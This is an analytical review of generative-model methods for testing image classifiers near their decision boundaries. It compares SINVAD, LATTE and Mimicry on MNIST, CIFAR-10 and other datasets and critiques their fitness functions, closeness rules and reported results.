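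The argument about length applies to random codes, but the codes of real images may have different lengths. In *Exemplar VAE* (2020), an ordinary variational autoencoder trained on MNIST used only about 24 of the 40 numbers in its code, while the rest barely varied from image to image. If the unused numbers stay near zero, real digits have shorter codes than random samples. But *Follow the Energy, Find the Path* (2025) reports that the 1,024-number codes of animal photographs have squared lengths close to 1,024, as the theory predicts. Testers should therefore measure the lengths of their own codes before choosing between a line and an arc. The calculation gives no reason to prefer an arc for StyleGAN's intermediate code *w*, which has no prescribed distribution.

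### SINVAD's genetic search

A line explores one direction, and the second image determines which. SINVAD instead searches in many directions around a seed for a nearby code that changes the classifier's answer. The 2020 paper and the expanded 2024 version use essentially the same procedure:

1. The encoder converts the seed, a random test image, into a latent code.
2. SINVAD makes a population of candidates by adding different random noise to copies of this code.
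3. The decoder turns each candidate into an image, and the classifier labels it.
4. SINVAD gives each candidate a fitness value and keeps those with the lowest values.
5. It combines pairs of surviving codes by taking the first part of one and the rest of the other, then adds a little noise.
6. It resets some of the numbers to their values in the seed's code, which concentrates the change in the numbers that matter most. Kang and colleagues found that this made the search much faster.

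Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each generation. The fitness is

fitness = ∞, if the classifier still gives the seed's class
fitness = distance between the candidate's code and the seed's code, otherwise

Giving an infinite value to every image that has not changed class rules those images out, but it does not guide the search towards the boundary, because a candidate with a probability of 0.51 for the source class scores no better than one with 0.99. The search must first cross the boundary by chance. The starting noise makes this easier by adding a standard normal value to each of the 400 numbers in an MNIST code. This moves the code by about 20, the length of a typical random code, so many first candidates are probably far from the seed. Once some candidates have changed class, the search mainly moves back towards the seed and tends to stop just beyond the boundary.

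SINVAD therefore searches for the smallest change to the seed, measured between latent codes instead of pixels. It does not require equal class probabilities, so low margins are a by-product. A targeted version assigns infinite fitness to every image outside a chosen target class. This version often finds nothing, and Kang and colleagues use its success rate to identify pairs of classes that a classifier confuses. The 2020 paper also describes a version for comparing two classifiers, which searches for images near the seed that the two classify differently.

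The 2024 version compares the margins of SINVAD's images with those of ordinary test images. Kang and colleagues generated 10,000 images each for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and 200 for ImageNet-32 (ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels).

| Dataset | Average margin, SINVAD images | Average margin, test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.064 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.133 | 0.919 |
| ImageNet-32 | 0.042 | 0.195 |

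A randomly chosen SINVAD image has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen test image about 99 per cent of the time on MNIST, 96 per cent on FashionMNIST and 78 per cent on ImageNet-32. The figure is lower for ImageNet-32 because the classifier already had low confidence on many ordinary photographs. A small margin is also less informative with 1,000 classes, because it compares only the top two.

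Ordinary test images are a weak baseline for a method that searches for class changes. Bisection can come much closer to a tie. The boundary images of Karimi and colleagues had an average difference of about 0.00004 between the two intended classes on MNIST. A tester could run SINVAD to find a promising direction, then bisect between the seed's code and the code SINVAD found.

In the 2020 paper, Kang and colleagues measured closeness to the boundary less directly, by randomly switching off some of the classifier's neurons (dropout) and recording how much its probabilities varied. On MNIST the variation was 0.75 for SINVAD's images and 0.14 for test images. The classifier's answers to SINVAD's images are therefore unstable, but dropout also moves the classifier's boundary, so the margin is the clearer measure. For the 2024 version, they also asked people whether the images looked ambiguous.

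### LATTE's single step

LATTE, a tool that Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, does not search at all. It encodes a seed and an "anchor", an image from another class, and moves the seed's code part of the way towards the anchor's. Duan and colleagues divide the line between the codes into ten equal steps and take three by default:

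new code = 0.7 × seed code + 0.3 × anchor code

LATTE interpolates between the latent codes of a seed and an anchor at t = 0.3. This step covers a fixed fraction of the line between them, so it is longer when the anchor is further away. LATTE makes one image per anchor and tries many anchors for each seed. To choose an anchor, it picks a class other than the seed's at random, then an image from that class, so every other class has an equal chance.

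The autoencoder is a VQ-VAE. Its encoder produces a set of vectors, and a quantizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025), an earlier paper on testing with the same kind of autoencoder, defines the nearest entry as the *c* that minimises ‖Z − c‖². Duan and colleagues compared three codebook sizes and an ordinary variational autoencoder, and chose a codebook of 512 entries. All three VQ-VAEs produced images whose statistics were closer to those of real images than the variational autoencoder's were.

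Duan and colleagues argue that quantization keeps the new image plausible. The decoder was trained on each codebook entry, but it may not have been trained on the new combination of entries, so the image can still be implausible. Quantization can also leave parts of the code unchanged over stretches of the line from seed to anchor. Suppose that a vector from the seed lies exactly on one codebook entry and the matching vector from the anchor lies exactly on another. Three tenths of the way along, the blend is still closer to the seed's entry than to the anchor's, so that part of the code stays the same unless a third entry is closer still. The image therefore changes in jumps, and bisection cannot narrow the gap across a jump.

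LATTE checks the image at t = 0.3 but does not locate the boundary. If the class changes at t = 0.37, that image still belongs to the source class, and LATTE moves on to another anchor. If the class changes at 0.05, LATTE returns the image at 0.3, which may be far beyond the boundary. A tester who wants a frontier pair then still has to search between 0 and 0.3.

### LATTE compared with SINVAD and Mimicry

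Duan and colleagues compared LATTE with SINVAD and with the 2025 version of Mimicry, which optimises a blend of StyleGAN's style layers. They gave each method the same 100 correctly classified seeds and 10,000 tests per seed, and averaged the results over ten runs. A test counted as a failure if the classifier predicted a different class than it had for the seed. The times below are for generating and classifying 10,000 images and exclude generator training.

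| Dataset and classifier | Failures: SINVAD | Failures: Mimicry | Failures: LATTE | Seconds: SINVAD | Seconds: Mimicry | Seconds: LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 | 11.8 | 38.3 | 8.7 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 | 11.4 | 39.4 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 | 13.5 | 41.8 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 612 | 4,062 | 4,802 | 13.1 | 39.2 | 9.1 |
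| ImageNet, VGG19 | 942 | 5,614 | 6,137 | 68.4 | 214.3 | 53.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 | 72.3 | 198.4 | 51.3 |

LATTE recorded 9 to 29 per cent more failures than Mimicry in about a quarter of the time, and at least six times as many failures as SINVAD. It changed the classifier's prediction at least once for every seed, compared with 98 or 99 per cent of seeds for Mimicry and 29 to 44 per cent for SINVAD. LATTE is faster because none of its images depends on the result of an earlier one, so it can decode and classify them in large batches, whereas the other two methods refine their candidates step by step.

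The failure counts are a less even comparison. Mimicry aims for equal probabilities, so an image with 0.50 for the source class and 0.49 for the target class almost exactly meets that goal, but it does not count as a failure under this rule. LATTE gains nothing from being close to the boundary and benefits from any step that goes well past it. Each method also used its own generator, so the results compare complete tools and do not isolate the effect of LATTE's anchors. A version of LATTE that moved in random directions would help isolate that effect, but the experiments varied only the step length and the autoencoder.

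LATTE also produced the greatest variety of new predicted classes per seed on every classifier, with the widest lead on ImageNet. This is partly by design, since it moves each seed towards every other class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and towards a broad sample of the 999 others on ImageNet. The result is still useful to a tester who wants to survey all of a seed's boundaries, but it is weaker evidence of how well the methods would perform with the same targets.

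To measure how far the images had moved from their seeds, Duan and colleagues used DINOv2, a network that converts pictures into general-purpose visual features. Their "semantic drift" is one minus the cosine similarity between the features of the seed and those of the new image, so identical features give 0. LATTE had the lowest average on each dataset:

| Dataset | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
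| MNIST | 0.135 | 0.159 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.124 | 0.142 | 0.103 |
| ImageNet | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.066 |

The standard deviations are between 0.046 and 0.067, larger than most of the differences between methods, so many LATTE images drifted further than some images from the other tools. We also can't tell whether a digit is still recognisable as itself after a drift of 0.112, because we don't know the typical distance between an ordinary 5 and an ordinary 6.

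### Longer steps and changed labels

Duan and colleagues varied the step from 10% to 50% of the line. Longer steps produced more failures, but the increase began to level off at 30% or 40%, while drift kept growing. At 50%, drift reached about 0.29 for LeNet-5 on MNIST and just under 0.18 for ResNet50 on ImageNet. They chose 30% as a compromise, after seeing that images more than halfway along the line increasingly resembled the anchor.

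The failure rule can count a correct answer as a failure. If the step were ten tenths, the decoder would reconstruct the anchor, and a perfect classifier would give the anchor's class. Because that class differs from the seed's by design, every test would count as a failure. At three tenths, the image should usually be closer to the seed, but some images may already clearly belong to the anchor's class, or may not clearly belong to either class. A classifier that changes its answer for such an image has not made a mistake.

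Duan and colleagues partly acknowledge this by describing a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not a definite error. They rely on the latent space and low drift to keep the images close in meaning to their seeds, but no person checked whether the images still showed the seed's class, or any class. The table therefore gives the number of changed predictions, an unknown share of which are faults. The autoencoder alone may cause some of these changes, since its reconstruction can change the classifier's prediction before the code has moved. A test with a step of zero would show how many, but the shortest step in the experiment was one tenth.

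The unit of the failure counts is also unclear. Each method had a budget of 10,000 tests for each of 100 seeds, or one million in total. Duan and colleagues define the failure count as a total, which would make LATTE's 2,982 failures on LeNet-4 0.3 per cent of the tests. But they report time per 10,000 tests, and if the failure counts use the same basis, the rate is 30 per cent. The ranking of the methods is the same either way, but the classifier's failure rate differs by a factor of 100.

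The results for LeNet-5 are also inconsistent. The main comparison gives 2,875 failures at the default step, while the step-length experiment gives more than 4,300 for what Duan and colleagues describe as the same set-up. The second figure is about 50 per cent higher, a wider gap than the one between LATTE and Mimicry on that classifier. The corresponding figures for ResNet50, 6,284 and "over 6,100", are consistent.

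### Disagreement between two classifiers

In a second experiment, Duan and colleagues counted failures by a rule that does not depend on the seed's class. They gave each generated image to two classifiers and counted a failure if the answers differed. If the image has one clear class, at least one classifier must be wrong. The experiment compared LATTE with SINVAD and with CIT4DNN, a tool that systematically covers combinations of latent-code values. Each method generated 10,000 images in total, so the unit is clear this time.

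| Dataset | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| FashionMNIST | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

The two MNIST classifiers have accuracies of 99.04 and 98.67 per cent. At least one must be wrong whenever they disagree, so they can disagree on at most 2.3 per cent of ordinary test images. They disagreed on 28 per cent of LATTE's images, at least twelve times as often. LATTE therefore finds regions where similar classifiers have different boundaries. It also covered more pairs of conflicting answers than the other tools, even when Duan and colleagues compared equal numbers of failures from each. However, two good classifiers may also disagree about a scribble or a digit halfway between 5 and 6, so people would have to look at the images to count how many of the disagreements are faults.

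## Swapping StyleGAN layers between two classes

SINVAD and LATTE change a latent code as a whole, so moving a digit towards a 6 can alter its slant, thickness and loop at once. StyleGAN feeds a separate copy of its code to each layer, so a tester can replace some copies and keep the rest. *Deep Learning System Boundary Testing through Latent Space Style Mixing* (Abdellatif, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this property in the first version of Mimicry, which copies style layers from an image of one class into the code of an image of another and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. Mimicry needs the classifier's probabilities but no access to the classifier's internals.

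### The search step by step

The tester chooses a source class, the number of pairs to collect, a list of layer sets to swap and a limit on the attempts per seed. Mimicry then works as follows:

1. It draws a random code for the source class, and the generator turns this code into the seed image.
2. The classifier labels the seed. If the answer is not the source class, the seed is already beyond the boundary, so Mimicry discards it and draws another.
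3. Mimicry takes the second most probable class as the target class.
4. It draws a random code for the target class.
5. For each layer set on the list, it copies those layers from the target code into the seed's code, generates the mixed image and queries the classifier.
6. If the classifier no longer gives the source class, Mimicry measures how far the mixed image is from the seed. If the two are close enough, it stores them as a pair and moves on to a new seed. Otherwise it remembers the best pair so far and continues.
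7. When it has tried every layer set, it draws a new target code. If it reaches the limit without finding a close pair, it stores the best one it has.

Because of step 7, the results include pairs that fail the closeness rule, and Abdellatif and colleagues count these separately. Like DeepJanus, the search targets frontier pairs and does not select for equal probabilities.

Mimicry either swaps a layer or leaves it alone. If a swap changes the image too much, Mimicry cannot halve the step as bisection can, so it has to sample another 6, which may change the image less. It also never checks that the classifier recognises the target image as a 6.

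In the printed algorithm, the mixed image's probabilities overwrite the seed's, so from the second target code onwards the choice of target class would depend on the last mixed image. Abdellatif and colleagues' written description instead bases the choice on the seed, which is probably what they intended.

### From a 5 towards a 6

In the paper's example, the seed is a handwritten 5. The classifier gives "5" a probability of 0.4, "6" a probability of 0.2, "8" and "9" 0.1 each, and the other six digits 0.05 each. These numbers add up to 1.1, so no real classifier could have produced them, but Mimicry uses only their order. The second most likely class is 6, so Mimicry generates a 6 and starts swapping layers between the two images.

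The generator has eight style layers, numbered 0 to 7. Swapping layer 3 gives this combination:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code taken from | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The classifier labels the resulting image a 6. If the image is close enough to the seed, the two form a frontier pair and the search ends for this seed.

Choosing the target requires the classifier to give some probability to classes other than the source. If it gives the source class a probability of 1.0, the runner-up is arbitrary or depends on tiny rounding differences. Abdellatif and colleagues treat such seeds as the worst case, in which the classifier provides no guidance.

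### From 256 layer sets to eight

The layer numbering follows from how StyleGAN2 builds a 32 × 32 image. In a copy of its code (Hugging Face's *DragGan / training /networks_stylegan2.py*), layer 0 acts on a 4 × 4 grid, layers 1 and 2 on 8 × 8, layers 3 and 4 on 16 × 16, and layers 5 and 6 on 32 × 32. Layer 7 controls only the final conversion of feature maps into colours. Abdellatif and colleagues call layers 0 to 2 coarse, layers 3 to 6 middle and layer 7 fine.

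Eight layers that can each be swapped or left alone give 2⁸ = 256 possible sets, including the one that swaps nothing. Abdellatif and colleagues rule out layers 0 to 2 because these determine the basic shape of the object. Replacing them could turn the 5 into a real 6. The remaining five layers give 32 sets, of which Mimicry uses eight:

- each layer alone: 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7;
- both layers of one resolution: 3 and 4, or 5 and 6;
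- all four middle layers: 3, 4, 5 and 6.

Swapping two layers of the same resolution together is meant to prevent visual errors that can appear when the layers depend on each other and only one changes. The single-layer sets still split these pairs, so they can still produce such errors.

Leaving the coarse layers out of the swap makes a mixed image more likely to keep its original label, but it also limits which parts of the boundary Mimicry can reach. A 5 and a 6 differ mainly in shape. A classifier might confuse the two when a 5 leans or widens in an unusual way, and a search that keeps the coarse layers fixed could easily miss such errors.

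Most of the eight sets also combine codes in ways that did not occur in the generator's training. Karras and colleagues mixed two codes during training by picking a random layer and using one code before it and the other after it. Only the swap of layer 7 has this form. Every other set returns to the seed's code after the swapped layers, so the code changes twice instead of once.

Karras and colleagues measured what mixing costs on their face generator. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. Images made from a single code scored about 4.4, whether or not training had included mixing. When they combined several codes, the results were:

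| Share of training images with mixed codes | One code | Two codes | Three codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.42 | 8.22 | 12.88 |
| 90% | 4.40 | 5.11 | 6.88 |

Training on mixed codes removes most, but not all, of the damage. This matters most for CIFAR-10, for which Abdellatif and colleagues used a generator that others had trained. Weißl and colleagues took their CIFAR-10 generator from *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, where the best settings for that dataset had mixing turned off. If Abdellatif and colleagues used the same network with those settings in their 2024 experiments, its mixed images may look worse than its ordinary ones for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

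### The closeness rule

A pair counts as close if it meets two conditions. With *o* for the seed image, *m* for the mixed image and ‖·‖ for the Euclidean norm, or length, of a pixel array, they are:

SSIM(o, m) > 0.95
0 < ‖o − m‖ < 1.2 × ‖o‖

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. Abdellatif and colleagues chose the thresholds after a trial on 100 seeds.

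The second condition excludes very little. If the seed has a norm of 10, the difference between the two images may have a norm of up to 12. A completely black image would pass, because its difference from the seed also has a norm of 10. Two digits of equal norm would pass if the cosine similarity of their pixels were above 0.28, so a 5 and a 6 with moderately overlapping strokes could qualify. The lower limit of 0 only excludes an exact copy.

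Abdellatif and colleagues describe the condition differently in their text, as limiting the norm of the mixed image to 1.2 times that of the seed. This would compare only the overall intensity of the two images, so any other digit with similar strokes would pass. They may have meant to limit the difference between the images to 20 per cent of the seed's norm, which would be strict, but neither the formula nor the explanation does this.

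The method therefore relies almost entirely on the similarity threshold. A value of 0.95 is hard to reach for a photograph, where texture fills the whole frame. It is probably easier to reach for a digit, because SSIM is usually an average over small windows and the black background matches perfectly in both images. The same threshold may therefore allow a more meaningful change on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

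### Seeds and classifiers

The experiment covered four datasets, each with its own classifier:

| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional network from the DeepJanus experiments | 99.11% |
| FashionMNIST | Pre-trained network from earlier work | 93.58% |
| SVHN, in greyscale | All-convolutional network | 95.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer with 86 million parameters | 97.47% |

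For each dataset, Abdellatif and colleagues generated 2,000 seeds that the classifier labelled correctly, spread evenly over the ten classes. Two authors independently checked whether each seed showed its intended class, and only seeds on which they agreed were kept. From these, the team formed a pool of 200 seeds: 100 that the classifier labelled with a probability of 1.0 and 100 that it labelled with a lower probability.

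The even split is useful for comparing the two groups, but an average over both does not predict how the tool would perform on ordinary images. Most ordinary digits probably resemble the fully confident group, given the large margins that Kang and colleagues measured on MNIST test images.

Abdellatif and colleagues ran Mimicry with a limit of 100 iterations per seed, once accepting any new predicted class and once accepting only the target class.

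### What the averages hide

They summarise the results as a boundary input for about 97 per cent of the less confident seeds and 55 per cent of the fully confident ones. The full results, out of 100 seeds per row, vary much more:

| Dataset | Classifier's confidence in seed | Any new class | Of these, close | Target class required | Of these, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Less than full | 98 | 85 | 82 | 52 |
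| MNIST | Full | 64 | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| FashionMNIST | Less than full | 99 | 80 | 99 | 81 |
| FashionMNIST | Full | 77 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| SVHN | Less than full | 100 | 85 | 100 | 83 |
| SVHN | Full | 71 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Less than full | 100 | 70 | 100 | 71 |
| CIFAR-10 | Full | 100 | 0 | 93 | 0 |

The 55 per cent is the average of eight numbers between 8 and 100. If any new class counts as a success, the average for fully confident seeds is 78 per cent. If the classifier must predict the target class, that average falls to 33 per cent, and most of it comes from CIFAR-10, which had 93 successes compared with 8 on MNIST.

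The table headings conflict with the text about which runs required the target class. In the text, Abdellatif and colleagues attribute the success rates of 98, 99, 100 and 100 per cent to runs that required it, but the table lists these rates under runs that did not. The headings are almost certainly right, because a stricter requirement should not raise the MNIST total from 82 to 98. The later comparison with DeepJanus also lists 162 boundary inputs for Mimicry on MNIST "without target preservation", which is the sum of 98 and 64.

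For the less confident seeds, aiming at the runner-up works well. Requiring the target class does not lower the success rate on three datasets, but lowers it from 98 to 82 per cent on MNIST. For digits classified with full confidence, aiming at the runner-up mostly fails. Mimicry changed the predicted class for 64 MNIST seeds when any other class counted, but reached the target for only 8, so adding features of a 6 to a clear 5 usually produced an image that was classified as neither. This is unsurprising if the choice of target was nearly arbitrary.

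The CIFAR-10 results differ, perhaps because of what the swapped layers control. Texture and fine structure are strong cues for telling a frog from a truck in a photograph, and the middle layers can carry them from one image to the other. A digit's class depends mostly on shape, and the coarse layers, which are excluded from the swap, control much of it. The generator could also contribute to the difference if it handles mixed codes badly, because a damaged photograph may lose the features that made the classifier confident.

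The closeness rule separates the two groups of seeds even more sharply. If any new class is acceptable, Mimicry found a close pair for 320 of the 400 less confident seeds but only 28 of the 400 fully confident ones, and 24 of those 28 were MNIST digits. When the new class had to be the target class, it found only one close pair among the 400 fully confident seeds. By the tool's own standard, then, it rarely finds a frontier pair for an image the classifier is sure about, and usually produces a considerably altered image that the classifier labels differently.

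A change in the classifier's answer is not necessarily a fault. Abdellatif and colleagues call every such change a misclassification, but human raters assigned only about 65 per cent of a sample of the images to the source class.

### Which layers changed the answer

For each dataset, Abdellatif and colleagues counted how many of the stored pairs each set of layers produced. When the classifier was less confident about a seed, the sets varied widely and often contained only layer 6 or layer 7. Layer 7 cannot alter the feature maps, only the way the generator converts them into colours or brightness. If swapping layer 7 alone changes the classifier's prediction, the seed was probably already very close to the boundary.

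These counts depend partly on the search order. Mimicry stops at the first close pair, so a set of layers that it tries early is more likely to be counted than an equally effective set later in the order. Abdellatif and colleagues list layer 7 first and the four middle layers last. If the tool follows that order, the counts exaggerate the share of the finest layers.

For fully confident seeds, they conclude that Mimicry needs the four middle layers together. This fits CIFAR-10, where every stored pair came from layers 3 to 6 or from layers 3 and 4. On SVHN, every successful set included layer 3. The conclusion does not fit MNIST, where all eight sets appear among the fully confident seeds, including every set with only one layer. The search order matters less for these seeds because Mimicry seldom found a close pair and so seldom stopped early.

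Even a single-layer swap does not identify the feature that caused the change, since it replaces all 512 numbers in that layer's copy of the code. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) raises a similar objection to the later version of Mimicry, which alters the whole code and so mixes features that matter to the classifier with others that do not. Its own tool, Detect, changes one feature at a time. Layer swapping falls between these two methods, because a tester can tell the scale of the decisive change but not whether a stroke became thicker or longer.

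### Speed

Mimicry needed far fewer iterations for less confident seeds than for fully confident ones. When it had to reach the target class, fully confident seeds took from 5 times as many iterations on CIFAR-10 to 19 times as many on MNIST. Abdellatif and colleagues report that fully confident seeds typically used all 100 allowed iterations, so the less confident ones would have needed about 20 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on MNIST.

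The search stops early only if it finds a close pair, so these numbers measure the time to find one, not the time to the first change of class. On CIFAR-10, no fully confident seed produced a close pair, so every search from such a seed should have used its full budget, even if the first swap changed the predicted class. The budget also caps the slower group's times, so the measured difference could have been greater with a larger budget.

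### Comparison with DeepJanus

Abdellatif and colleagues compared Mimicry with DeepJanus on the three datasets for which DeepJanus has an editable description of the input. Both tools used the same pool of seeds, and Mimicry could accept any new class. "Label coverage" is the share of possible wrong answers that a tool's boundary inputs reached.

| Dataset | Boundary inputs: Mimicry | Boundary inputs: DeepJanus | Label coverage: Mimicry | Label coverage: DeepJanus |
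|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 162 | 63 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| FashionMNIST | 176 | 88 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| SVHN | 171 | 31 | 0.80 | 0.23 |

Mimicry found at least twice as many boundary inputs as DeepJanus on every dataset, but its totals include pairs that fail the closeness rule. Counting only close pairs leaves 109 on MNIST, 83 on FashionMNIST and 86 on SVHN, which removes its lead on FashionMNIST. This comparison may understate Mimicry's relative performance, because DeepJanus favours similar pairs without imposing a maximum distance, so some of its pairs might also fail the rule.

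Mimicry stores one result per seed, even if it closely resembles an earlier one, whereas DeepJanus filters out near-duplicates. This may partly explain DeepJanus's smaller totals. DeepJanus ran for 1,000 iterations here. If an iteration is one generation of its evolutionary search, its runs were a quarter as long as Riccio and Tonella's original digit runs.

The difference is largest on SVHN, where DeepJanus's tracing method works poorly but a StyleGAN can learn the shading and background of house numbers from the training images. This is good evidence for using a learned generator on such images, but it does not show that swapping layers is better than other ways of searching the generator's latent codes.

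Label coverage depends on how many inputs a tool finds. Ten source classes with nine possible wrong labels each give 90 combinations. DeepJanus's 31 inputs on SVHN could cover at most 34 per cent of them, so its score of 0.23 is weak evidence of how varied the inputs from a longer run would be. On FashionMNIST, DeepJanus found half as many inputs as Mimicry but covered almost the same share of combinations.

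## Optimising the blend of layers towards equal confidence

The 2025 version of Mimicry, which Weißl and colleagues published in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, mixes each style layer in an adjustable proportion, whereas the 2024 version can only swap whole layers. An evolutionary algorithm changes these proportions until the classifier gives two classes nearly equal probabilities. The search returns one boundary input, which may lie on either side of the boundary, instead of the pair of images that the 2024 version stores.

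### One weight per layer

As in the 2024 version, the search starts from two latent codes. The first, w₀, produces the seed, and the second, w_g, produces an image of the target class, the classifier's second choice for the seed. For each style layer, Mimicry computes

w′ = k × w₀ + (1 − k) × w_g

where *k* lies between 0 and 1 and has its own value for each layer. Suppose that one number in a layer's code is 2.0 for the seed and −1.0 for the target image. With k = 0.7, the blended number is 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × (−1.0) = 1.1. If every *k* is 1, the generator reproduces the seed, and if every *k* is 0, it produces the target image.

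The generator for 32 × 32 images has eight style layers, so eight weights describe a candidate. The 2025 version can search the whole eight-dimensional cube of possible weights. The cube's 256 corners, where every weight is 0 or 1, are the layer swaps from which the 2024 version took its short list. The diagonal from the seed's corner to the target's, where all weights are equal, is ordinary latent interpolation.

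Mimicry can change the coarse layers, which the 2024 version left unchanged. This lets it find boundary inputs that differ from the seed in shape, such as a 5 whose lower stroke has half closed. It can also turn the 5 into a real 6, because neither of its two objectives rewards similarity to the seed. The weights start at random values, so a typical first candidate is already about halfway between the two codes.

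All candidates in a search are mixtures of the same two codes, so if both digits are upright, the search is unlikely to reveal how the classifier handles a slanted one. Mimicry has to draw new codes to test that.

### Scoring the balance between two classes

The first objective measures how evenly the classifier divides its confidence between the source and target classes. With one target class, as in the experiments, it is

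balance = |p_source − p_target| ÷ (p_source + p_target)

The value is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one of them is zero. The algorithm minimises this value, although the paper describes it as rising when the probabilities become more similar.

Weißl and colleagues judge the final images by a different number, the boundary distance. They compare the classifier's full list of probabilities with an ideal list that has 0.5 for each of the two classes and 0 for all others:

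boundary distance = √[(p_source − 0.5)² + (p_target − 0.5)² + the squares of all other probabilities]

Suppose the classifier gives "5" a probability of 0.48, "6" 0.44 and "8" the remaining 0.08. The balance is 0.04 ÷ 0.92 = 0.043. The boundary distance is √(0.02² + 0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10. Both numbers indicate a good boundary input, but they can also disagree:

| Source class | Target class | Other classes | Balance | Boundary distance |
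|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 on one class | 0.043 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 on each of eight classes | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 on one class | 0 | 1.10 |

The third image is also perfectly balanced, yet it is three times as far from the ideal as the second. The classifier gives 40 per cent of its confidence to eight other digits, which may mean that the picture is a scribble. The fourth image is perfectly balanced too, but the classifier gives almost no confidence to either class, and the image's boundary distance is larger than that of an unmodified, confidently classified 5.

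Weißl and colleagues intended the objective to reward images for which the two classes have most of the total confidence, but the denominator does not achieve this. The formula depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so dividing both by four, from 0.48 and 0.44 to 0.12 and 0.11, leaves the balance at 0.043. Minimising the boundary distance would have avoided the problem.

### A target class that can change

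Mimicry can change its target class during the search. If a blend of a 5 and a 6 starts to resemble an 8 to the classifier, the search can switch to the boundary between 5 and 8. Weißl and colleagues argue that this helps where several boundaries meet and prevents the search from getting stuck near a class it cannot reach.

A changing target also helps somewhat in the fourth case in the table. If the target changed to the class with probability 0.90, the balance would become 0.85 ÷ 0.95 = 0.89, and the algorithm would treat the image as a poor candidate. Changing the target does not help in the third case, where all the other classes have low probabilities.

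However, the second latent code was chosen for the original target, so the search may end with an image that mixes features of a 5 and a 6 while the classifier has similar confidence in 5 and 8. Such an image can be informative, but a tester who wants to examine confusion between two specific classes needs a fixed target. On their project page, Weißl and colleagues recommend targeted search especially when only a few pairs of classes have a meaningful boundary.

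### Rewarding new combinations of weights

The second objective favours candidates whose weights differ from those already in the population. For each new candidate, Mimicry finds the nearest list of weights among the parents and computes

novelty score = 1 − (distance to the nearest parent ÷ √number of layers)

Lower novelty scores are also better. Dividing by √8, the distance between opposite corners of an eight-dimensional unit cube, keeps the score between 0 and 1. If a candidate differs from its nearest parent by 0.5 in two of the eight weights and matches it in the rest, the distance is √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71 and the novelty score is 1 − 0.71 ÷ 2.83 = 0.75.

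The novelty score is meant to stop the population from gathering around one mediocre solution. DeepJanus has a similar reward that compares the inputs themselves, whereas Mimicry compares only the weights. If the two latent codes are almost identical in some layer, changing that layer's weight from 0 to 1 earns a good novelty score but barely changes the picture.

The two objectives also conflict near the boundary. Getting from a balance of 0.05 to 0.01 probably requires a small adjustment to a good parent, but small adjustments score poorly on novelty.

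### How the algorithm weighs two objectives

Because the objectives conflict, Mimicry uses an algorithm that relies on dominance rather than combining them into one number. Under the usual definition, given in *Genetic Programming for Evolving a Front of Interpretable Models for Data Visualisation* (2020), one candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

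For example, a candidate with a balance of 0.04 and a novelty score of 0.70 dominates one with 0.10 and 0.80. Neither dominates a third candidate with 0.20 and 0.50, which is less balanced but more novel. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front.

In each generation, the generator turns every list of weights into an image, and the classifier returns its probabilities. The algorithm scores the images on both objectives, keeps the best candidates, recombines their weights and slightly changes some of the weights. The algorithm needs a rule for selecting a varied subset when the front holds more candidates than it can keep.

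Mimicry uses AGE-MOEA-2, whose special feature is how it measures the spread of candidates. *Monolithic Elastic Metasurface Design for Advanced Wave Manipulation* (2025), an engineering paper that applies the original AGE-MOEA, explains that older algorithms measure spread in the same way whatever the shape of the front, which works best if the front is a straight line. AGE-MOEA first estimates whether the front is straight or curved, then adapts its measure of distance to that shape. AGE-MOEA-2 improves the estimate.

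The final front contains a range of compromises between the objectives. A tester looking for a boundary input would normally take the candidate closest to equal confidence and ignore the rest, so novelty matters only as an aid to the search.

### The experiment

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD and DeepJanus on MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN, and with only SINVAD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each tool had to find ten boundary inputs for each of ten classes and could query the classifier up to 15,000 times per input. That allows 1.5 million queries per tool on each dataset, and nearly 20 million in all.

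The classifier was always a WideResNet-50-2, a widely used convolutional network. For ImageNet, Weißl and colleagues used a pre-trained copy that was 81.6 per cent accurate over all 1,000 classes. They trained the classifiers for the other four datasets themselves, reaching more than 90 per cent accuracy on all but CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 81 per cent. Using one architecture makes the datasets easier to compare, but leaves open how far the results hold for other kinds of classifier. The CIFAR-10 network is also much less accurate than the one in the 2024 experiments, so its decision boundary probably lies closer to ordinary photographs.

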